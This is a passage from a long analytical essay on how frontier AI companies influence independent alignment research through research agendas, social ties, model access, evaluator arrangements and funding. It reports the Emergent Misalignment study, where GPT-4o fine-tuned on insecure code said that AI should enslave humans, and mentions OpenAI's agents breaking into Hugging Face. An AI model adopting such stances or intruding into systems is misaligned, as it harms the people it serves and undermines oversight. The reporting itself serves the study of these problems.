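It is harder to show that outsiders take projects from these lists. Funders do read them. The Canadian call for proposals *Fonds d'alignement* (CIFAR, 2025) links to Anthropic's list and DeepMind's 2025 plan, alongside project proposals from Redwood. But CIFAR did not simply adopt the labs' priorities, since it also invites work on cryptography, complexity theory and cognitive science, which Anthropic's list barely covers. Anthropic also refers applicants for its own fellowship to the list, which gives them a reason to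 study it.

Model forensics is a better example of outsiders taking up a lab's subject, though it involved supervision as well as publication. The field investigates whether a model's suspicious behaviour came from bad intent or from something innocent, such as ambiguous instructions. DeepMind's interpretability researchers worked on it themselves, then supervised outside work to help establish the field. According to Shah and Farquhar, DeepMind's wider safety team has advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years.

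Labs don't always emphasize the same concerns. Shah and Farquhar believe their team at DeepMind helped persuade the field to value a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Many researchers had dismissed this reasoning as unfaithful to what the model was doing. The DeepMind team argued that on hard tasks a model needs to write its reasoning down, so the text must contain useful information. Anthropic's list put more emphasis on the possibility that models systematically misrepresent their reasoning. Outside researchers would have started from different concerns depending on which company's emphasis they followed.

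One entry on Anthropic's list could be used to test the list's influence. The company suggested automatically searching for inputs on which a strong model behaves in ways that would surprise a weaker one, and said it knew of nobody who had explored this. If papers on the problem appeared soon afterwards and cited the list, that would be fairly good evidence that outsiders use it, but nobody seems to have counted such papers.

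Outsiders can also choose from lists that don't come from labs. Open Philanthropy published a guide to 21 research directions, with about a hundred example projects, as part of a call for grant proposals. A list probably influences more people when it comes with grants. Google DeepMind has since attached funding to a research topic of its own choosing. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), it and several partners announced up to $10 million for work on the safety of interacting agents, a topic that Anthropic had put under "miscellaneous".

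### Friends, offices and former colleagues

Researchers in Berkeley or London may learn what lab staff care about through social contact, without needing a published list. OpenAI offers its safety fellows desks at Constellation, beside fellows from other programmes. MATS says its cohort visited Google DeepMind's London offices during one extension in 2024. Fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort met local researchers over lunches and dinners at shared offices, and the median fellow gained five professional connections during the programme.

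Several alumni in the 2024 MATS survey valued these contacts highly. One called learning about the field "an osmosis process" that included talking to people at parties. Another had joined a shared office in London and now had friends in various organisations who passed on information. Newcomers learn things from these contacts that no syllabus could teach them, and they also learn which questions their friends find interesting.

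Some of the contact is planned. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Program Manager, Alignment* is for someone to find out who in the safety community is working on what, what they care about and which collaborations are worth pursuing. The manager may also run fellowships and events. This work lets OpenAI learn more about the community than most members know about OpenAI, though any large research organisation might want it done and outsiders could benefit from it.

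Careers and marriages connect organisations that are supposed to check one another. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of. When Transformer described these links, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. People who spoke to Transformer thought researchers generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith.

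Criticising friends, or people whose help one may need, is awkward even in good faith. The blogger Brangus writes in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend* that many people in AI safety consciously criticise labs less in public to stay on good terms with them, and that many have told Brangus so directly. Their reasons include access to models and the chance of working with a lab later. This is one person's report of private conversations, and it concerns public criticism, not the choice of research topics. But a study of a lab's failings is a form of public criticism, so people who avoid criticising labs would probably avoid such studies too. Brangus has friends at Anthropic and criticised the company anyway, so these ties discourage criticism but don't prevent it.

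Close ties can also give researchers the same blind spots. According to a critical paper quoted in Transformer, studies of "scheming" by AI models are at risk of groupthink because a small, overlapping set of people writes most of them. The concern is that these researchers are too ready to find dangerous behaviour in models. Such findings are unflattering to the companies that sell the models, so a close community can distort research without favouring the labs.

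Defenders of these ties argue that a small field needs them to work quickly. Few people worked on alignment for close to a decade, so it isn't surprising that they know one another. Academics often marry colleagues too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. A researcher who can message a friend at a lab may learn in minutes that an experiment has already failed. Saving that time matters a great deal to people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years.

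Lab staff can warn a researcher off an experiment that has already failed. That is a good reason to talk to them often, but a weaker reason to talk mostly to them and their friends. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for not publishing in mainstream venues, one of which was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Those colleagues are less likely than outsiders to suggest a question the group hasn't considered.

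## Model access and which questions can be studied

A friend at a lab can tell a researcher which experiments have failed, but usually can't give her the model access she needs to run her own experiments. The company controls access through its products, its terms of use and a small number of private agreements. Its choices affect research agendas because a question that takes an afternoon to study with one kind of access may be impossible to study with another.

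### From the chat window to company records

The postdoc who suspects that a chatbot is less candid about its own maker than about its maker's competitors could test this in several ways, depending on her access to the model. The table is ordered roughly from least to most access and covers closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters (the weights).

| Access | Question it makes possible | Who had it in late 2026 |
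|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Does the chatbot dodge questions about its maker? | Anyone |
| Programmatic queries, sent by a script | Does the difference hold over thousands of prompts with the company names swapped? | Any paying customer |
| Output probabilities | How close did the model come to a critical answer it didn't give? | Customers, for some models |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on one's own data | Does training on flattering company text make the model less honest about other subjects? | At OpenAI, existing users of the service, until January 2027 |
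| Hidden reasoning text | Does the model consider its maker's interests before it answers? | Lab staff and selected evaluators |
| Version without safety training | Did safety training cause the evasiveness? | Lab staff and selected evaluators |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs | Does the model register a criticism that it leaves out of its answer? | Lab staff, and outsiders only by special arrangement |
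| Weights | Which parameters produce the evasiveness, and does removing it damage anything else? | Lab staff |
| Training data and company records | Did anyone train the model to be evasive, and did the company know? | Lab staff; selected evaluators see some records |

Output probabilities can save a great deal of sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the postdoc asks for a yes or no on whether the company has broken a safety promise, and the model says yes with probability *p*. If she sees only the answers, she has to ask *n* times, and her estimate of *p* has a standard error of

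√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model gives a particular answer 1 per cent of the time, a researcher must sample 9,900 answers to estimate that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. If she can read the model's probabilities, she needs only one query. This advantage shrinks for long answers, which can express the same opinion in many wordings, and for models that reason before answering, because their reasoning varies from run to run.

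*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls access "black-box" when a tester can only send prompts and read the model's output. The paper includes access to hidden reasoning and to versions without safety training in this category, since the tester still sees only what the model writes. A company could provide either without exposing the model's internals, so it must have other reasons for withholding them. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning from users.

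Deeper access can also reverse a study's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which testers who manipulated a model's internals found dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting had missed. Access to a version without safety training helps because, when an ordinary model fails a dangerous task, the tester may not know whether it lacks the ability or its safety training is suppressing it.

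Evaluators also need time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR (2026) reported having ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 a year later. With so little time, evaluators mostly rely on tests they already have, because developing new ones takes longer. A short deadline therefore favours familiar questions even if the company doesn't restrict the topic.

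Companies decide who gets more than ordinary access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo, and the British and American government institutes as examples of organisations that have had it. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so other researchers can't easily learn what kind of person or project it accepts.

### Research credits, terms of use and legal risk

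Most independent researchers use the same interfaces as paying customers, sometimes with a subsidy. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered credits worth up to $1,000, the same as Anthropic's usual grant. Applicants have to describe their projects, and company staff choose who receives credits. The credits pay for models that anyone can buy access to, so they lower the cost of a study but don't expand the range of questions researchers can investigate.

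At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 50 million tokens, or 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That is more than enough to compare a chatbot's candour about different companies, but it covers only ten runs of an AI agent that works for hours and uses 5 million tokens per run. Company preferences about topics therefore matter more for expensive experiments. If Anthropic turned down the postdoc's application, she could probably pay for her study herself and wouldn't have to tell the company about it in advance.

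The terms of use apply regardless of who pays for access, and they commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, reverse engineer the system or use its outputs to build a competing model. Asking a chatbot about its maker is unlikely to break any of these rules. Testing whether it can be talked into giving dangerous advice may require breaking the rule on safeguards, and a researcher who trains another model on its outputs may be unsure whether that model counts as a competitor.

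*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warned that companies could sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts, and that this risk discouraged useful work. Several companies had promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws in good faith, but much safety testing was not covered or not clearly covered. The paper called on companies to extend the protection to safety research and to stop suspending accounts for it. It also objected to relying on access programmes, because a company that selects its own testers can favour friendly ones.

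US law offers researchers limited help. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety testing from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account, which many researchers are more likely to face than a lawsuit. A researcher who loses an account halfway through a study can lose months of work.

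### A finding that depended on public fine-tuning

One of the best-known alignment results of 2025 came from outsiders using a commercial product. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. The team then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

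On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Misaligned answers also appeared on a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, but at a rate of about 6 per cent, so the choice of the eight questions made the effect look larger.

Comparison groups helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not make the model misaligned, and neither did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and what the code implied about the assistant's intentions seemed to matter. The team also produced the effect in open-weight models, though it was generally weaker.

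OpenAI had sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o to developers since August 2024, so nobody at the company had to approve the research question. The team discovered by accident, during other work, that training a model on insecure code could make it say that humans should be enslaved, so it couldn't have described the finding in an application for special access. A reviewer might also have considered a proposal to test for this effect a waste of credits.

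The outside team that discovered the effect couldn't look for its cause in GPT-4o, because only OpenAI insiders had access to the model's activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI examined those activations and found patterns that controlled the behaviour, including one the researchers associated with a "toxic persona".

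A newcomer can no longer repeat the original experiment. OpenAI closed fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and every fine-tuned version of it on 14 January, although it may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

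OpenAI presents the retirement of old models as routine, and there is no sign that it ended the service to prevent awkward research. Whatever the motive, outside researchers are losing this access because it came through a product that OpenAI is withdrawing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the models' raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Later that year, Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

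Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

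METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

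Readers can still examine the benchmark evidence. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the redacted evidence was stronger than the published evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Without the full version, other researchers can't build on the redacted evidence or check it for mistakes.

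As part of the study, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but the company withdrew that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as confidentiality or the demands on its staff. But the check would have tested the company's conduct, and outsiders cannot do it without the company's records.

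The arrangement did leave room for disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR still considers its future access to companies. In the acceleration study, it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. In the risk report on four companies, METR wrote that the need for good working relationships had affected the project's design and smaller decisions. Companies could leave the project without anyone being told, and METR contested only the redactions it thought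 mattered a good deal.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful editor might have cut those, but ordinary editing is a less likely explanation for its efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies", because policymakers and customers have good reason to want such comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report. Even so, these choices are unusually direct evidence that dependence on access can affect which questions an independent organisation answers in public. An evaluator in METR's position would find the postdoc's study awkward because it compares companies.

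Anthropic has since offered less restrictive publication terms, but to an organisation that it chose. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes and can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. For the acceleration study, it could redact anything that wasn't public. METR may also say whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

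### What open-weight models can replace

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, read its probabilities and inspect its activations without asking anyone. She can also keep her copy, so another team can repeat her experiment years later. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reproduced the emergent misalignment result in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters. This let outsiders study the effect's causes at modest cost, even though they couldn't inspect GPT-4o's internals.

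Even people with mentors at a lab rely on these substitutes. In its 2026 call for security fellows, Anthropic says that fellows will mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. A fellow may therefore have a generous computing budget and weekly advice from someone who works on Claude, but no way to inspect Claude's activations. Because a researcher can have mentorship without privileged access, or the reverse, the two are separate channels of influence.

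This also limits how much model access can explain about the fellowships' effect on research topics. If most fellows work with models that academics can download, academics with the money and know-how could run many of the same experiments. A fellow's mentor may still know from private experiments which results on open models are likely to hold for the company's own models, but the fellow can benefit from that knowledge without access to them.

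Open models are poor substitutes when a researcher is studying a particular product, as the postdoc is. Researchers also can't use them to learn how well a company monitors its systems or whether it keeps its promises. For that they need company records, which the labs control much as drug companies control their compounds and trial data.

Open weights usually come without the training data. A researcher can find out what a model does and often something about how, but not which training documents led to that behaviour. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, which makes them valuable for studying how data affects behaviour. But they are much less capable than the best closed models, and some behaviour that worries alignment researchers may appear only in very capable systems.

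Researchers risk choosing questions to fit the models they can download. Someone interested in honesty may study how a small open model represents false statements because she can measure that. She may then put aside the question of whether a company trained its chatbot to protect the brand. Her project may well be the better use of her time, but if many researchers make the same choice, the field will learn a lot about models in general and much less about the companies that make the most powerful ones.

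### The labs' reasons for limiting access

Labs have serious reasons to be cautious about giving access. Anthropic says that some of its knowledge from safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A model without safety training could help an attacker directly. Researchers have even used output probabilities to work out secret details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who visits several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

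Many alignment researchers would accept part of this case for their own reasons. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast should not want Anthropic to publish its most effective training methods. The redactions in METR's study may therefore have protected the public as well as the company, but outsiders can't judge how much they protected each without seeing what Anthropic removed.

Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can reduce most of these risks while giving more access. A tester can run approved experiments on internal activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For more sensitive material, companies can use reading rooms on their premises, temporary accounts and logs of everything a visitor does. Other industries already give auditors access in these ways. Confidentiality agreements also help, though they protect secrets partly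 by restricting what the tester may publish.

These answers are convincing for a few professional evaluators, but less so for hundreds of independent researchers, because each one would need vetting and some supervision from employees who have other work. Proposals to guarantee access have to account for this staff time. A company that can accommodate only ten outside projects will have to choose which to accept, and its staff will naturally see the most value in projects that help with problems they already recognise.

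Security is a weaker reason for withholding older models than newer ones, because their designs are usually less valuable to competitors and the public has had time to discover much of what they can do. Yet companies tend to switch old models off instead of opening them up. Keeping GPT-4o available to a small group of researchers would require some money and staff time from OpenAI, but it would let the researchers check published results on the model that produced them.

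## Money from AI companies and their employees

Researchers who use open-weight models still need money for rent and computing. A funder can influence what they study by writing the call for proposals, which determines what they can apply to do, and by choosing which proposals to fund. A funder that does both has far more influence than one that only provides the money.

Money from AI companies and their employees reaches alignment researchers in four ways. Companies award some grants directly and also pay into pooled funds that others run. Employees donate their own money, and foundations advise them on where to give.

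### Grants that companies award themselves

When a company runs its own grant programme, its staff usually write the call for applications and choose the recipients. Anthropic's free credits work this way, and Google DeepMind and its partners chose the subject of their $10 million programme before any outsider applied.

These programmes are small next to what the companies give to causes other than alignment research. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. The San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced another $50 million from the company for Bay Area nonprofits.

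Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. As a result, outsiders benefit from Anthropic's alignment budget mainly through fellowships. A hundred Anthropic fellows, each using $15,000 of computing a month for four months, would cost the company $6 million before stipends. OpenAI's largest announced grant for outside alignment research, which went to the Alignment Project, was only slightly bigger. Anthropic's fellows work on questions that fit the company's priorities, whereas the Alignment Project's grantees work to priorities that OpenAI doesn't set.

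### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Total funding has reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21 per cent of it.

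AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of all applications.

Applicants first sent a short proposal, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor", and a panel that did not include the sponsors judged the results. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that at this last stage each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic therefore had a formal way to influence who won, though only among applicants who had passed the most selective stage, and the guidance doesn't show that Anthropic used it.

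OpenAI joined too late to do the same. It announced its grant in February 2026, after applications had closed in September 2025 and experts had reviewed the proposals. OpenAI said its money would not influence selection but would only increase the number of vetted projects that AISI could fund. If AISI had spread the £27 million evenly over the 60 projects, OpenAI's share would have paid for about twelve of them. Some of the total may be for later rounds, so the real number could be lower.

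Funders don't appear to have had a formal say in the list of research priorities either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published it within two days of opening the fund, under the names of eight people, including Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving. The team wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. AISI said a group of expert advisers would "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. The advisers include Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research.

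OpenAI could not have shaped this list as a funder, because it joined six months later. Anthropic backed the fund from the start and might have commented informally, but there is little sign that it did, because the fund's scope extends well beyond Anthropic's own list of research problems. The clearest condition from a funder came from CIFAR, which contributed up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research.

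The winning projects also look different from a typical lab mentor's. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing an AI system meant to explain and check hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. AISI picked these three to illustrate the portfolio's range, so they may be more varied than the other 57.

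The fund has limits that suit the companies. It pays for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, and AISI's guidance for applicants says to consider how their work fits "industry or regulatory needs". The postdoc would have to propose a way to reduce the chatbot's evasiveness as well as a way to measure it. A study of whether companies keep their safety promises would be out of scope. But AISI set those limits itself, and government research funds often restrict their calls to a theme. Later rounds will be a better test of the companies' influence, because OpenAI will be a funder from the beginning and, if the scoring rule stays, can rate applications too.

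### Pledges and shares at Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. It raised a record $81.3 billion and reached a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Many of its 5,300 employees stand to become millionaires, and many have promised to give some of the money away.

Reports of these promises often add together money at very different stages. The table separates the stages and includes two grants for comparison. The values in the first four rows change with Anthropic's share price.

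| Money | Approximate value | Status in late November 2026 | Use for alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Pledged, not legally binding | Recipients undecided |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 a share | Pledged | Up to each donor |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $53 billion at $95 a share | Promised, payable in shares | Likely to follow donors' choices |
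| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Set aside, still under Anthropic's control | None announced |
| Anthropic's gift through the San Francisco Foundation | $50 million | Committed, with the first $500,000 granted | None |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Granted | All of it |

The largest and least certain sum is the 80 per cent of their shares that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away. The company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its stock market filing, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. Donating the shares wouldn't end their ties to the company, since a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stake and still help control the founders' majority vote, as Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth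 nearly $80 billion*.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. If the match goes wherever the employee chooses, as is usual in such schemes, a longer-serving engineer who gives $1 million in shares directs $4 million. She can fund a friend's research group without a call for proposals or a review panel.

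Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard (2026) found in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that nonprofits were preparing for the money but not counting on it soon. Anthropic also works with providers of donor-advised funds. Money in these charitable accounts counts as donated for tax purposes, but the donor still recommends where it goes. The accounts have no annual payout requirement, so shares an employee donates in 2027 might not reach a researcher for years.

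The Public Benefit Fund has even less connection to researchers. Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares into a company it wholly owns, and its board may add more as the share price rises. Anthropic has said possible uses include large donations to nonprofits and payments to groups of people, with AI's effects on workers as its main example. By late November it had given no timetable for payments.

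Very little of this wealth can be shown to have reached alignment research. The first four rows of the table total about $250 billion at the offer price, and none of that can be traced to an alignment project. The only sizeable company grant with a public amount is OpenAI's $7.5 million. AISI also named Anthropic as a backer of the Alignment Project but gave no figure. Some staff have probably donated already, since Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but personal gifts rarely become public.

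The promised money also depends on how investors value the companies that independent researchers are supposed to examine. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes this link as an overlooked danger to independent scrutiny. Anthropic's share price fell from about $95 on the Thursday of its stock market debut to $87.64 the following Monday, which cut the estimated value of the fund, the employee pledges and the match by $12 billion.

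In theory, a nonprofit whose findings lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent would reduce future donations by about $1.4 billion. The nonprofit itself would lose only a tiny share of that money, so the share price alone gives it little reason to avoid a study that might hurt the company. It would have a much stronger reason if the study might annoy a donor who pays a third of its budget.

### Coefficient Giving and the donors it advises

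New donors who work full-time at a lab have little time to assess research proposals, and many will ask for advice. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, also advises other donors. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Transformer counted far less, $205 million, over much the same period as the 2024 and 2025 figures, perhaps because those figures include commitments that Coefficient had not yet published.

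The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists the main funders and estimates what each gives. Coefficient accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the total of these estimates for 2025 and about 55 per cent for 2026. These shares are approximate because many of the amounts are guesses and some money is counted twice, when one funder gives to another.

Coefficient's share is falling partly because of money tied to AI companies. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. The Axios journalist Bradley Olson notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that the foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so alignment researchers may see only a small part of the money.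 Still, the field could become more dependent on the labs as it tries to reduce its reliance on Coefficient.

Coefficient's own money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally.

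The personal ties are closer than the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. These ties give Coefficient's staff reasons to think well of Anthropic and mean that Anthropic employees looking for advice will often know somebody at Coefficient.

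Coefficient decides both what it wants done and who gets the money. It increasingly looks for people to run projects it thinks are missing. Its staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had helped write the Alignment Project's priorities.

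Coefficient defends the change by pointing to work that nobody applies to do. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists examples such as policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. Moving quickly also makes sense for a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years. But an open call lets a stranger propose a question the funder had never considered, while headhunting tends to reach people grantmakers or their friends already know. Coefficient still accepts general applications, though.

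Many promising founders are thought to work at frontier labs. If they leave to start nonprofits, they will have more freedom to study their former employers, and they will bring know-how that outsiders lack, along with views they formed at a lab. The effect on research topics is hard to predict, since a scientist who resigned over a company's conduct would set up a very different organisation than a scientist who left on good terms would.

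Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges the risk of concentration and asks other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Coefficient admits that it was slow to see the growing value of technical safety work, and is glad that a smaller fund supported some in the meantime. It also says that Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding, such as grants to conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy.

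Many of Coefficient's main grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source, so each dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more from Good Ventures. This gives new donors a lot of influence, but they aren't necessarily independent of Coefficient, which in 2025 was already advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety. If Anthropic's employees ask it for a list of grants, their donations will reflect many of the judgements behind Good Ventures' grants, although Coefficient can also recommend projects that Good Ventures has declined to fund.

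The amounts could be large enough for this to matter. At $87.64 a share, the employees' pledges and Anthropic's match are worth about $70 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $700 million a year, twice what Coefficient committed in 2025.

### The dispute over which groups get funded

Karnofsky led the February 2026 update to Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company recommended that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. The policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Transformer quotes Karnofsky as noting that many employees are part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Some evaluators, including METR, restrict such donations.

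A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The commenter expected them to favour research that makes AI safer while the companies carry on, such as monitoring and evaluation, over groups that want the companies to stop. The commenter also warned that critics could portray nonprofits that take the money as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders, which might damage the nonprofits' credibility even if the money never influenced their work.

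Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the organisation because Coefficient's staff "serve Anthropic's interests". A pause would be bad for Anthropic's business. But one would also expect a refusal if Coefficient's grantmakers simply thought that the campaign wouldn't work or would do harm.

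Donors can reply that they fund what they believe in. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies take more steps that reduce risk without slowing them down. Someone who finds this convincing is more likely to join Anthropic, and would probably fund the same kind of research if their money came from somewhere else. Critics call the argument motivated reasoning. Both sides expect Anthropic employees to give little to PauseAI, so a low figure would not show which side is right.

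Donors whose financial interests might conflict with their convictions are more informative. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). He also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give roughly $30 million in 2026. His priorities for the fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches, and committees with veto power. His stake in Anthropic has evidently not stopped him from supporting restrictions that could reduce the stake's value. But he is only one donor, and unlike lab employees, he has no lab colleagues who might be disappointed by what he funds.

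In late 2024, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, which addressed prospective donors, Coefficient was turning down most work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. This research threatens no company's profits, so Coefficient evidently rejects whole areas for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. That weakens PauseAI's inference from its own rejection, though Anthropic's interests may still have mattered in that case.

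Coefficient also pays for some scrutiny of labs. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, had invited that investigation. A large grant for an uninvited investigation of Anthropic would be stronger evidence of Coefficient's independence.

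Campaign donations are public, so they are rare evidence of how employees spend their own money. Transformer found that Anthropic staff had given $401,250 to four politicians, including the New York assembly member Alex Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener, both of whom AI safety advocates see as champions. These employees were willing to support politicians who might regulate their industry. Their donations were in line with those of Anthropic itself, which has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards.

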